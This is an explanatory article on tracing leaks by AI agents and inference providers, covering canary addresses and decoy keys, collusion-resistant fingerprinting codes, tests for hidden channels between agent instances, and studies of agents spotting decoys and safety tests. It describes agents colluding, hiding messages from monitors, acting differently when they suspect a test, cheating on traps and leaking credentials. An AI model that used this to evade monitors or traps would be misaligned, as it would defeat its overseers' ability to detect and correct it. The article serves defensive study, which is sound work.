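The Chinese lab's own system opened the addresses. It opened them for about two-thirds of the prompts that asked for no data collection or for ZDR, compared with more than half of all prompts. These figures give no sign that the setting protected anyone. They also don't show that asking for privacy attracted attention, since the two groups of prompts may have taken different routes.

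On OpenRouter, one option limits a request to ZDR providers, and another excludes providers that may store data. Opting out of training on prompts gives weaker protection, because a provider can store data without training on it. Dragos recommends choosing providers by name and checking that the privacy settings change where requests go. A customer can check this by sending matched sets of marked prompts with and without a setting, then comparing their routes and the alarms they trigger.

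### How much an opened address proves

The marks in a prompt differ greatly in what their use shows:

| What happens to the mark | What it shows | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A program opens the address at once | A system found the address in the text | A link preview, a search tool or a security scan |
| A program opens the address days later | Somebody stored the address | A delayed security scan |
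| Someone checks whether a key works | A person or program took the key from the text | A scanner that looks for exposed keys |
| Someone types in a password | A person read the password | Staff investigating an alarm, though they shouldn't try it |
| Someone uses a key to look for more secrets and create users | An attempt to exploit the key | None that is plausible |

The second row depends only on timing. Dragos sent a secret address to one large American provider's search service in a single request, and the provider was still visiting that address more than two months later. Opening the page once may have been part of the search, but a visit two months later means the provider had kept the address.

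*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter emailed customers to warn that outsiders might have read their prompts to models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and the models' answers. Test addresses had been opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts that contained them. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) says Reuters reported on 26 November that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company whose systems exposed the data. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) relays the same story and says that the parties who opened the addresses were unidentified. MiniMax is therefore very probably the lab in Moore's report.

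MiniMax had already explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from ZDR requests. The company said it had recorded only web and network addresses. Apart from the opened addresses, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone outside had seen the prompts or answers.

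A security scanner would explain most of the evidence. It would open addresses from a large share of prompts, ignore the customer's privacy setting if nobody had built it to check, and work through a backlog days later. It would also leave the AWS keys alone, and Dragos reported only opened addresses and attempts to copy repositories in the lab's case, not used keys. The attempts to copy repositories are harder to explain. A scanner might open the repositories' locations because they are also web addresses, but it would have little reason to copy the code.

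In another incident, someone posted a prompt's secret address in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the address, so the person who posted it must have got the rest elsewhere. Dragos concluded that this person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

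The eight characters don't quite show that, because a log containing only web addresses would also have held the complete address. Employees looking into Dragos's complaint might have searched such a log for the eight characters, found the address and sent it to colleagues, who clicked on it. In that case, the six visits would show that the company stored the address and that people saw it, but not that anyone read the rest of the prompt.

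Even by MiniMax's own account, part of a prompt was stored and used although the customer had asked for no storage. A private web address can also be as sensitive as a password, because anyone who has it may be able to open the document it links to. The evidence doesn't establish that MiniMax or anyone else stole the credentials in those prompts. But Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised users of three of those models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed. That is sensible advice, because replacing a key takes little effort and users can do it without knowing whether MiniMax did anything wrong.

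A firm could test the explanation by sending two sets of prompts, one containing an address and a password for the page it opens, and the other containing only the password and the server's name in ordinary words. A system that collects addresses would respond to the first set but not the second. If somebody tried the passwords, the explanation would be wrong. MiniMax says it has turned off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. Deleting them protects customers but also removes the record that could have shown what the system collected.

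### What the companies have confirmed

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter withdrew ZDR status from some of the 125 endpoints because the researchers had flagged the provider, and from the others as a precaution, so the figure isn't a count of endpoints that Dragos caught leaking. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run the tests continuously, and is checking network routes for companies that forward requests to others. An endpoint must pass validation before it regains ZDR status.

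OpenRouter links to notices from three providers, whose contents KIberblick summarises. With MiniMax's explanation, they give four public accounts:

| Company | What it says happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts | Three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
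| Novita | A routing error sent more requests to MiniMax than customers had been told to expect | Some MiniMax requests, with no dates given |
| MiniMax | Its security system stored and opened web addresses from prompts | Some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests |

Dragos hasn't named the three providers that attackers broke into, and by 1 December OpenRouter hadn't named the three it removed. Neither has said whether the two groups are the same. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) repeats three names for the removed providers from a post on X, qualified with "apparently". OpenRouter hasn't confirmed those names, and a router can remove a provider that wasn't broken into.

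Matching dates are much weaker evidence of which providers were breached than matching keys, which only Dragos and the providers can compare. Together AI's last main date falls in mid-July, when the earliest breach began, and Phala's period includes the largest breach's late-October windows. But Phala describes an attacker reading requests on a server that was processing them, whereas Dragos placed the largest breach's thief at the front door. The two accounts might describe the same break-in from different sides, or two break-ins in the same month.

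In Together AI's case, some evidence comes from the decoys themselves. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) tells customers that the incident affected a subset of the prompts sent to its service in June and July. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the company had kept samples of requests for software testing, and the outsider tried secrets found in them. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the samples included five decoy credentials from security researchers.

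Five decoys is a small number. If the researchers had sent a tenth as many prompts, the samples would have contained 0.5 decoys on average, and the chance of finding any would have been only about 39%.

The five decoys also could not have identified the coding agent, which had never received a marked version of anything. The agent had published the credential while working on a public code project, and the outsider then used it to download the samples from a private repository. Investigators could trace the leak to Together AI through the decoys in customers' prompts, but the company had to find the agent in its own records.

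## When several agents leak together

The thief behind the largest breach in Dragos's test held about 200 differently marked requests. Anyone with two versions of the same text can compare them, and the places where they differ are probably the marks. If a leaked passage combines several versions, the registry may match it to no instance, or to one that had nothing to do with the leak.

A *coalition* is a group of two or more suspects that pool their versions to hide who leaked. The effect is the same even if the agents don't plan it together. An attacker who hijacks two instances with the same hostile web page receives both versions, and a thief who copies a backup may hold all 1,000.

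### Four instances and three marks

Suppose four instances have the pricing file, with a two-way wording choice in three places:

| Place | 417 | 418 | 419 | 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the discount starts | early March | the start of March | early March | the start of March |
| Who gets it | customers | customers | customers | buyers |
| What a manager does | must approve it | has to approve it | has to approve it | must approve it |

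Instances 417 and 418 compare their files and find differences in the first and third places. Both files say "customers", so they can't tell that this word is a mark. They now have three options:

- They can delete or reword both places. Only "customers" remains, which clears 420 and leaves three suspects.
- They can combine "the start of March" with "must approve it". No instance received that combination, so the registry has no match.
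- They can combine "early March" with "has to approve it". That is exactly 419's version, and the registry names an innocent instance.

The two can frame 419 without knowing anything about it, but they can't frame 420 because neither of them has the word "buyers", which they would need.

The danger is greater with ten two-way choices and 1,000 instances. Two versions typically differ in about five places, so they can be mixed to produce 32 combinations, including the two originals. Nearly all the other 30 belong to innocent instances, because 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations are in use. An extra choice, set so that every version has an even number of second options, exposes any single change, but half of all mixtures would still pass that check.

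Fake credentials resist mixing, because half of one key joined to half of another opens nothing. The Dragos thief had 200 keys to compare, and each still led back to one request. Different keys also don't look suspicious, since every instance should have its own. But fake credentials help only if the thief tries to use them, so a firm that wants to trace the text itself needs marks that survive mixing.

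### Traitor tracing and the marking assumption

The theory began with pay television and databases. Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994), in *Tracing Traitors*, designed ways to find the source when legitimate subscribers pass on protected data. Each subscriber's decoder held its own selection of keys, and a pirate with several decoders could build a new one by mixing their keys.

Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, summarise the simplest of these designs. If the firm expects at most *c* colluders, it prepares 4*c* versions of each marked place and gives every suspect one of them at random. It then accuses the suspect who matches the leaked copy in the most places. With *n* suspects and an accepted error probability of *ε*, the number of places is

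4*c* × log₂(*n*/*ε*) / 3.

For 1,000 instances, three colluders and a 1% chance of error, this comes to 67 places with 12 versions each. The three colluders supplied all 67 places between them, so at least one colluder must match the leak in 23 or more. An innocent instance has a one in 12 chance of matching at each place, so on average it matches in five or six.

Few files have 67 places that a firm could word in 12 ways. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, therefore worked with two versions of each place. Their codes rely on the *marking assumption* that a coalition can alter a mark only where its copies differ. Under this assumption, agents 417 and 418 cannot change "customers", because the word appears in both their copies.

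Marks with only two versions can never identify a leaker with certainty when instances may have leaked together. Suppose two of three instances did so, and the leaked copy has the wording that most of the three received in every marked place. Any two of them could have produced it, because each pair includes at least one instance with that wording in each place. Whichever instance the investigator accuses, the other two might be the source. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013) point out in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* that adding more two-version marks never removes this problem, so the firm has to accept some small probability of error.

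Boneh and Shaw's basic code shows how tracing can still work. For four instances, it divides the marked places into three large blocks, with option 0 or 1 in each place:

| Block | 417 | 418 | 419 | 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The firm scatters the places through the file in a secret order, so nobody else can tell which block a place belongs to. Suppose 418 and 420 leak together. Their copies agree throughout the first block and differ everywhere in the other two, so they can't tell those two blocks apart. If they choose an option at random wherever their copies differ, the leaked copy has no 1s in the first block and about 50% 1s in each of the other two.

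Only 418 has different options in the first and second blocks, so a coalition without 418 couldn't have treated those blocks differently. The jump from 0% to 50% therefore incriminates 418. Everyone except 420 has option 1 throughout the third block, so the 0s there incriminate 420. The second and third blocks differ only for 419, and the leaked copy shows no difference between them, so there is no evidence against 419.

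These percentages are reliable only if the blocks are large. According to Blayer and Tassa, the code's length grows with the cube of the number of suspects, multiplied by a logarithm. For 1,000 suspects, the cube alone is a billion. Boneh and Shaw shortened the code by combining it with Chor and colleagues' scheme, so that its length depends mainly on the fourth power of the coalition's size.

### Tardos's code

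*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) reduced the fourth power to a square by making every mark random. Here, *c* is the largest coalition the firm wants to trace, and *e* is the highest chance it will accept of wrongly accusing any particular innocent instance. If *c* is 3 and *e* is 0.00001, the chance of accusing at least one innocent instance among 1,000 is at most 1%.

1. **Length.** The firm calculates *k*, which is ln(1/*e*) rounded up, and prepares 100*c*²*k* marked places. Here *k* is 12, so there are 100 × 9 × 12 = 10,800 places.
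2. **Biases.** For each place, it draws a secret number *p* between 0 and 1. It does this by picking an angle *r* at random between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a sliver at each end, and setting *p* = sin² *r*. This produces more values near 0 and 1 than in the middle. The slivers keep *p* at least 1/(300*c*) away from both ends, which is 1/900 here.
3. **Bits.** In each place, every instance independently receives option 1 with probability *p*, and otherwise option 0.
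4. **Scores.** When a copy leaks, the firm looks at the places where it has option 1. An instance that also has option 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and an instance with option 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.
5. **Threshold.** The firm accuses every instance whose total exceeds 20*ck*, or 720 points here.

The scores give more weight to rare matches. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the leaked copy has option 1. An instance that also has option 1 gains 3 points, and an instance with option 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent instance has a one-in-ten chance of having option 1, so on average it gains 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0 points.

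If the leaked copy has option 1 in half of the 10,800 places, an innocent instance's total will typically be within about 73 points of zero, far below the threshold of 720. The three colluders' scores add up to about 3,570 on average, however they mix their copies. That is about 1,190 each, so at least one should pass the threshold.

The extreme biases make this possible. Where *p* is close to 0 or 1, the colluders usually all hold the same option and, under the marking assumption, must leave it in place. When that option is the rare one, each of them gains many points.

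The firm has to guess *c* in advance. If the real coalition is larger than *c*, the firm may catch nobody, but the limit on falsely accusing innocent instances holds for a coalition of any size.

### What it costs to trace three colluders

Tracing a lone leaker among 1,000 instances takes ten two-way marks, compared with 10,800 for a coalition of three. Doubling the coalition to six would quadruple that to 43,200. Adding suspects increases the number of marks much less, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of suspects.

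Mathematicians have since made the code much shorter by improving the scores and the proofs. Blayer and Tassa proved that 85 could replace 100. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) reduced the number to 23.79 by also scoring the places where the leaked copy has option 0, which Tardos ignored.

| Result | Constant | Coalitions covered | Places for the example |
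|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original code | 100 | Four or more | 10,800 |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | Two or more | 9,180 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, any size | 23.79 | Two or more | 2,466 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, limit | 4.93 | Very large | About 510 |
| Lower bound for any two-way code | 2 | Very large | About 210 |

Blayer and Tassa note that Tardos's proof covers only coalitions of four or more, so the 10,800 places in the example have no proven guarantee, though the 2,466 do have one. The last two rows show the effect of the smaller constants, but a real coalition of three would need more places than those rows show.

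*Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014) describes a scoring rule that reaches the lower bound for very large groups, so better mathematics could improve little on it, at least with two options per place.

Codes often work with fewer marks than the proofs require. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations with 100 suspects, a coalition of 20 and error rates of 1%, a constant of 6.4 was enough, though the best proof required about 38. The colluders did best by choosing option 1 whenever they could. A firm can prevent that by tossing a coin for each place to decide which wording counts as option 1 and recording the result in the registry.

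The way colluders mix their copies also affects how many marks the firm needs. Laarhoven compares several strategies and reports that large coalitions are hardest to trace when they copy each place from a randomly chosen member. If the firm knew that the colluders would always choose option 1 whenever any of their copies had it, the task would be ordinary group testing, and about 30 marks would in theory be enough for three colluders among 1,000.

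A short pricing file might hold 20 wording choices, so 2,466 marks would take 124 files, and the coalition would have to leak all of them. A large table is more practical. In a table of 2,500 addresses, a firm could mark each row by writing "Street" or "St", although a program that standardizes addresses would remove every mark at once. Having more options per place also shortens the code. In the large-coalition formula, using *q* options divides the length by *q* − 1, so a code with four options per place requires a third as many places as a code with two.

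### Issuing new marks after each leak

With a single set of marks, the firm may catch only one member of a coalition. The members can agree to leak 417's copy unchanged, and nothing in that copy distinguishes 418 from an innocent instance. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) contrasts this with *dynamic* tracing, in which the firm watches what leaks and changes the marks before the next release.

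Amos Fiat and Tamir Tassa introduced dynamic tracing for broadcasts that pirates retransmit live. Their method extends the search by halves to several leakers:

1. All 1,000 instances start in one pool. A leak shows that the pool contains a leaker, so the firm splits it into two halves and gives each half its own version of the next file.
2. When one half's version leaks, the firm splits that half again. The other half returns to the pool, which has a separate version.
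3. If the pool's version leaks, the pool contains another leaker, and the firm splits it into a second pair of groups.
4. When a group of one leaks, the firm has found a leaker and cuts it off. The search for the others continues.

With three leakers, there are never more than three pairs of groups plus the pool, so seven versions are enough. In general, the method needs 2*c* + 1 versions for *c* leakers. Finding each leaker among 1,000 instances takes at most 11 leaks, so finding all three takes at most 33. The method never accuses an innocent instance, provided that the colluders can leak only versions they hold and that nobody else has those versions.

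Writing seven convincing versions of everything can be hard. Laarhoven and colleagues adapted Tardos's code so that the firm needs only two options per place and can prepare all the marks in advance. After each leaked piece, the firm updates the scores and cuts off any instance whose score passes the threshold. The remaining colluders then have to supply the next pieces, so their scores rise until the firm has caught them all.

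Dynamic tracing works against pirates who keep leaking after losing a member because they have customers to keep. AI agents may have no such reason to continue. Tassa's *Low Bandwidth Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes* counts it as a success if the traitors stop, and a broadcaster might too. But a firm whose remaining leaker has stopped still has an unidentified compromised instance with access to its files. Dynamic tracing therefore suits long-lived suspects, such as tools and model hosts, that leak whatever passes through them.

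### When a language model rewrites the text

The marking assumption doesn't hold for wording, because a language model can rewrite every sentence, including those where the copies agree. A film pirate, by contrast, can choose between two versions of a scene but can't easily shoot a third. Agents paraphrase as part of their ordinary work, so the assumption can fail even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

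Nuida (2009) calls a code *robust* if it still works when a coalition erases a limited number of marks that it couldn't detect by comparing copies. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, note that Tardos's code isn't robust in this sense. A variant by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery is, and its length grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the share of marks that may disappear. Allowing for the loss of half the marks doubles the length, and allowing for 90% multiplies it by ten. Cohen and colleagues warn that the code has "very large constants" even with no allowance for lost marks.

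Robust codes are designed for coalitions that choose which marks to erase, so a firm may not need one if the losses are accidental. An agent that paraphrases a file has no access to the biases, so the surviving marks are roughly a random selection and form a shorter Tardos code. If 10% survive, the firm would have to start with about 24,660 marks to keep the 2,466 it needs.

Swapped marks are harder to deal with than missing ones. If 417 rewrites "early March" as "the start of March", the investigator sees a valid but wrong mark. Cohen and colleagues use a definition of robustness that lets marks go blank but not change into the other option. A firm can reduce the problem by marking with facts, because a model that rewrites a sentence about 14 warehouses is unlikely to replace it with one about the year the customer opened its first shop. But a file with a dozen optional facts carries only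 a dozen marks, so 2,466 marks would take about 200 files.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by marking what the model writes instead of what it reads. The company that runs the model uses secret keys to influence its choice of words, with a different combination of keys for each user. If every instance counted as a separate user, 417's paraphrase of the pricing file would lose the file's marks but carry 417's own. If several users combined their outputs, the company could still identify at least one of them and would almost never accuse a user who wasn't involved.

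Each passage carries the mark for one randomly chosen place in the user's code, so many passages would repeat a place that an earlier one had already covered. Filling all 2,466 places would therefore take about 20,000 passages. A code twice as long would need only about 3,400 if it could tolerate half its places being empty.

This protection ends if the thief uses a different model to rewrite the text. It also doesn't work when the model has no choice of words, such as when it must recite the Gettysburg Address exactly.

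Coalitions can also combine marked copies of a model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) considers customers who average the weights of their copies. The owner can recover how often each code symbol occurs in the average, so every member leaves some trace. A mixture of texts is harder to trace because each place has only one member's wording. As with text, a larger set of possible marks lets the owner trace larger coalitions.

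### Testing whether one instance informs another

The firm can also use marks to detect, before anything leaks, that instances are sharing information. If no permitted route connects instances A and B, the firm can give a fact only to A and check whether B's output depends on it.

Suppose 417 is A and 88 is B. The firm runs 100 trials, with both instances starting afresh each time:

1. It tosses a coin and tells 417 which of two practice orders, blue or green, will get a second check.
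2. It gives 88 a task that involves choosing one of the two orders to process first. Nothing in the task favours either order.
3. Someone who doesn't know the result of the toss records 88's choice.
4. The firm counts how often 88 chose the order that 417 was told about.

If nothing passes between the two agents, there should be about 50 matches. This holds even if 88 prefers blue, because the coin picks blue only half the time. The coin also rules out the more misleading explanation that the agents think alike. Two instances of one model often make the same choice without any contact, so 88 might have matched 417 anyway if 417 had picked the order itself.

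The firm should mix these trials at random with two kinds of control:

| Group | Who learns the fact | Matches expected without a hidden route | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 417, in its normal surroundings | About 50 | Information is reaching 88 |
| Isolated control | An instance with no shared tools, memory or network | About 50 | The fault lies in the coin, the task or the scoring |
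| Informed control | 88 itself, in its instructions | Close to 100 | 88 ignores the fact, so the test can't detect anything |

A reasonable threshold is 66 matches, which would happen by chance about once in 1,100 tests. If 88 learns the fact in half the trials and guesses in the rest, it should score about 75, and the test would detect this about 98% of the time. But if 88 learns the fact in only one trial in ten, it should score about 55, and the test would nearly always miss it. Detecting such a weak connection reliably would take about 1,900 trials.

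The firm could record the choices of all 999 other instances at the same time. About one of them would reach 66 matches by chance, so any instance that reaches 66 needs a second test with new coin tosses.

A positive result shows that the information arrived but not that anyone meant to send it. Perhaps 417 saved a note in shared memory, or a tool stored its last request and showed it to 88. The firm can close one possible route at a time and repeat the test. If the matches fall to 50 when it separates the two instances' memory, shared memory was probably the route.

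A negative result is weaker evidence. Agent 88 might know the fact and not act on it, or agent 417 might not have passed it on. The fact should therefore be one that a coalition would have reason to share, which is why the example uses an upcoming check.

### What is known about hidden messages

This test is needed even if a monitor reads every message between two instances. Cohen and colleagues build their marks on methods that make marked text indistinguishable from a model's ordinary output to anyone without the key, however many samples they examine. They note that hiding messages in a model's text is a closely related problem. If two instances shared such a key and could control their own word choices, a monitor might find nothing unusual in their messages, even though 88's behaviour would still depend on what 417 knew.

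Rewording would probably destroy a message hidden this way, as it did in Raz and colleagues' experiment with identifiers hidden in a small model's word choices. A firm can use this in the A-to-B test by having a separate model reword everything that passes between instances. If the matches then fall to 50, the information was probably in the wording. Otherwise, it was in the content or took another route.

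The identifiers in that experiment came from a program rather than from agents that had decided to conspire, so the experiment didn't measure how often agents hide messages from the people who run them. Open sharing, however, was common in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests. An investigator who finds two instances' marks in one leaked passage should therefore check shared folders, memory and ordinary messages before suspecting a secret code.

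## When the leaker expects traps

Companies publish how marks and decoys work, security staff discuss them where agents can read the discussion, and language models learn from public text. An instance that leaks on purpose, or an attacker directing one, may therefore know how the firm is looking for the source. How much that helps depends on what exactly it knows:

| What the leaker knows | What still works | Why |
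|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Marks and decoys of almost any quality | It has no reason to reword text or leave a useful-looking key alone |
| That traps exist | Convincing decoys, marks in facts, a separate credential for each instance | It can't avoid everything that might be a trap without giving up real targets |
| How the firm makes its traps | Fakes made in the same way as the real items, and marks chosen at random | The method doesn't reveal the random choices |
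| Which items are traps | Logs, limits on access, and marks issued since it found out | It can avoid every old decoy and copy or remove every old mark |

A firm should assume that a leaker knows how it makes its traps. Cryptographers make the same assumption. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle, now named after him, that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In leak tracing, the key is the registry and the particular marks.

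Juels and Rivest's random password endings meet this standard. A thief who has read their paper still faces 20 equally plausible passwords. PHANTOM's fake AWS keys don't, because anyone who knows they are one character too long can pick them out. A firm testing its decoys by asking staff to tell them from real items should therefore first explain how it makes them. If the staff still do better than chance, the decoys depend on keeping the method secret.

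A leaker's ability to avoid a trap also depends on when the alarm goes off. A leaker can examine a fake key before deciding whether to use it. But a honeytoken of the kind Anthropic tested raises an alarm as soon as the agent's software sends the honeytoken's text to the model, so the agent can't inspect it first and can only avoid it by not looking around. Anthropic's 93% result comes from recorded sessions, which can't show how many honeytokens an agent would encounter if it were trying not to explore.

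### How well AI agents recognise decoys

Many models recognise a decoy and choose it anyway. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Horizon3.ai of a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, describes a test in which 21 models answered 174 questions by picking what they would attack from material such as file listings and web requests. The models chose decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. Even when a model identified a decoy in its reasoning, it still chose it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised far more decoys than Llama 4 Maverick (98% against 10%), but the two chose decoys at similar rates (73% and 68%).

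Choosing an item on a questionnaire is much less risky than using a stolen key, so these rates may overstate how often a cautious agent would take real bait. They do suggest that recognising a trap and avoiding it are separate abilities.

Agents recognise far more decoys when they are told what to look for. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested AI attackers on free decoy programs that imitate servers and industrial equipment. Some agents received a prompt explaining the known signs of these decoys, while others had the same models and tools but no explanation. Across 1,544 attack reports, the explanation raised the share of decoys correctly identified from 19% to 97%. The agents mistook a real service for a decoy in only 0.7% of cases.

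Both groups had collected nearly the same evidence, so the agents without the explanation had seen the signs without understanding them. A decoy that works today could stop working as soon as someone adds a paragraph to the attacker's instructions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, had already concluded that models can find these signs automatically.

Good results against agents that aren't looking for traps are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will work against agents that are. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, protected all 11 of their practice machines with decoys and traps that exploit weaknesses of language models. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the attackers in such tests had no instructions for recognising deception.

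### What the ARTEX runs show

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports a test from November 2026 of ARTEX, the attack program that one of the thieves in the Dragos case used. Tracebit gave it limited access to a copy of a company's AWS environment containing nine traps. It ran a version of ARTEX 59 times with six models, and every run touched a decoy:

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective |
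|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |

In most runs, the agents touched a trap within five minutes. Each alarm included the AWS identity responsible, which gives an investigator a much better start than the hundreds of log entries ARTEX can produce. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without the traps and in 11 of 59 with them.

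Tracebit sells decoys and built the environment itself. More importantly, ARTEX wasn't designed to avoid traps. Google's incident responders, whom Tracebit cites, say that such programs give up stealth to gain speed. The 59 runs are strong evidence about an attacker that searches widely and fast, but they don't show what a patient one would do. GPT-6 Astra took longest to touch a decoy, but it also never reached an objective, so it may simply have been slower.

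The fall from 58 successes to 11 also doesn't show whether the traps made the attack harder or drew the agents elsewhere. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that can distinguish the two, using an isolated copy of each real target. In its experiments with ARTEX, every confirmed break-in happened on a copy, so the decoys had diverted the attacker.

A small experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) found the opposite. Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a real weakness, a debugging page that displayed a working key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the real key and copied the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the page's real key with a fake one. A smaller model used the fake in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system cut it off each time.

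Removing the page also prevented all 20 thefts, so the fake key's added benefit was showing who had tried. These were small models attacking one simple target, but the decoys failed because an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to explore, and that applies more widely.

### Nine decoys and one real key

A leaker can avoid every alarm by leaving alone anything that might be a decoy. But then it also leaves the real targets alone. Suppose instance 417 gets into another instance's storage and finds ten keys, nine of them fake, and can't tell them apart:

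| What 417 does | Chance of getting the real key | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tries none | 0% | 0% |
| Tries one at random | 10% | 90% |
| Keeps trying until one works | 100%, if nobody stops it | 90% |

If the leaker gains *V* from the real key and loses *C* by getting caught, trying one key is worthwhile only if 0.1*V* is greater than 0.9*C*, which means *V* must be more than nine times *C*. An instance that exists for four minutes may have very little to lose, so the risk of getting caught won't deter every leaker.

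The last row shows why the firm has to respond quickly. One wrong key sets off the alarm, and after that 417 loses nothing more by trying the rest. In a separate test, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the start of the login that triggered the alarm, which would be fast enough to limit 417 to one try.

The decoys work only if 417 can't tell them from the real key. Suppose it discards the keys it recognises as fake and picks one of the rest at random. If it recognised decoys at the same rate as the agents in *Rouxii* that had no explanation, it would pick the real key about 12% of the time. At the rate of the agents that had the explanation, it would do so about 87% of the time. This calculation assumes that 417 judges each key separately. Fake keys from a good generator should also be much harder to recognise than the decoy programs in *Rouxii*.

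The firm can also try to make the leaker discard the real key. One of Tracebit's nine traps was a fake security report that labelled genuinely vulnerable resources as honeypots. If a leaker that recognised 97% of decoys also rejected the real key half the time, its chance of getting that key would fall from 87% to 44%.

Decoys can keep a wary leaker away from other instances' keys and files, which might be fake. But the leaker knows that its own keys and files are real, so catching it leaking those still requires marks and logs.

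### When an agent thinks it is being tested

An AI agent may also avoid a decoy because it suspects a safety test. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found this suspicion expressed in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, up from 27.7% for the previous model. An evaluation of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found signs of such suspicion in 77% to 95% of runs when the test had an obvious safety conflict, and in 25% to 67% when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research.

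Real surroundings seem to make a trap harder to recognise. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) placed their tests in codebases that Google's alignment researchers use, and the Gemini models seldom recognised them as tests. A decoy in a firm's working systems has the same advantage.

The effect of this suspicion on behaviour is less clear. Models may behave better if they think they are being tested, which would make Siren's results look too good. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) reports that O'Rahilly told *Wired* that other experiments suggest the opposite, and that Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. In that case, Siren's rates of misaligned use would overstate what happens in real work.

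peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the reverse in a few days of tentative tests. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one trap, but in only 7% after a line in the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the other traps, yet it did on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a weak scoring system.

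The two findings may concern different temptations. An agent that believes nothing is real has a reason to go ahead in a hacking exercise, as Mythos 5 did when it uploaded malicious software, but a reason to hold back on a task that measures honesty. Leaking a confidential file could resemble either case, so a firm can't assume that agents that recognize a test will look better than they are, or that they will look worse.

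Anthropic's figures don't settle it either. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that reviewers examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

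For tracing, peralice's result is the more worrying. An instance that behaves perfectly around anything resembling a trap may still leak through ordinary work, and an investigator who looked only at its decoy record would clear it.

### What a quiet month proves

Suppose other evidence has left a 50% chance that 417 is compromised, and the firm then watches it for 30 days without an alarm. An honest instance touches a decoy on one day in 1,000, so it has about a 97% chance of a quiet month. A compromised instance that knows nothing about decoys touches one on half of all days, so its chance is about one in a billion. If 417 would know nothing about decoys even when compromised, the quiet month means it is almost certainly honest.

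Now suppose a compromised 417 would avoid 90% of the decoys. Its daily chance of an alarm falls from 50% to 5%, and it has a 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% chance of a quiet month. The probability that 417 is compromised after such a month is

0.5 × 0.21 / (0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.18.

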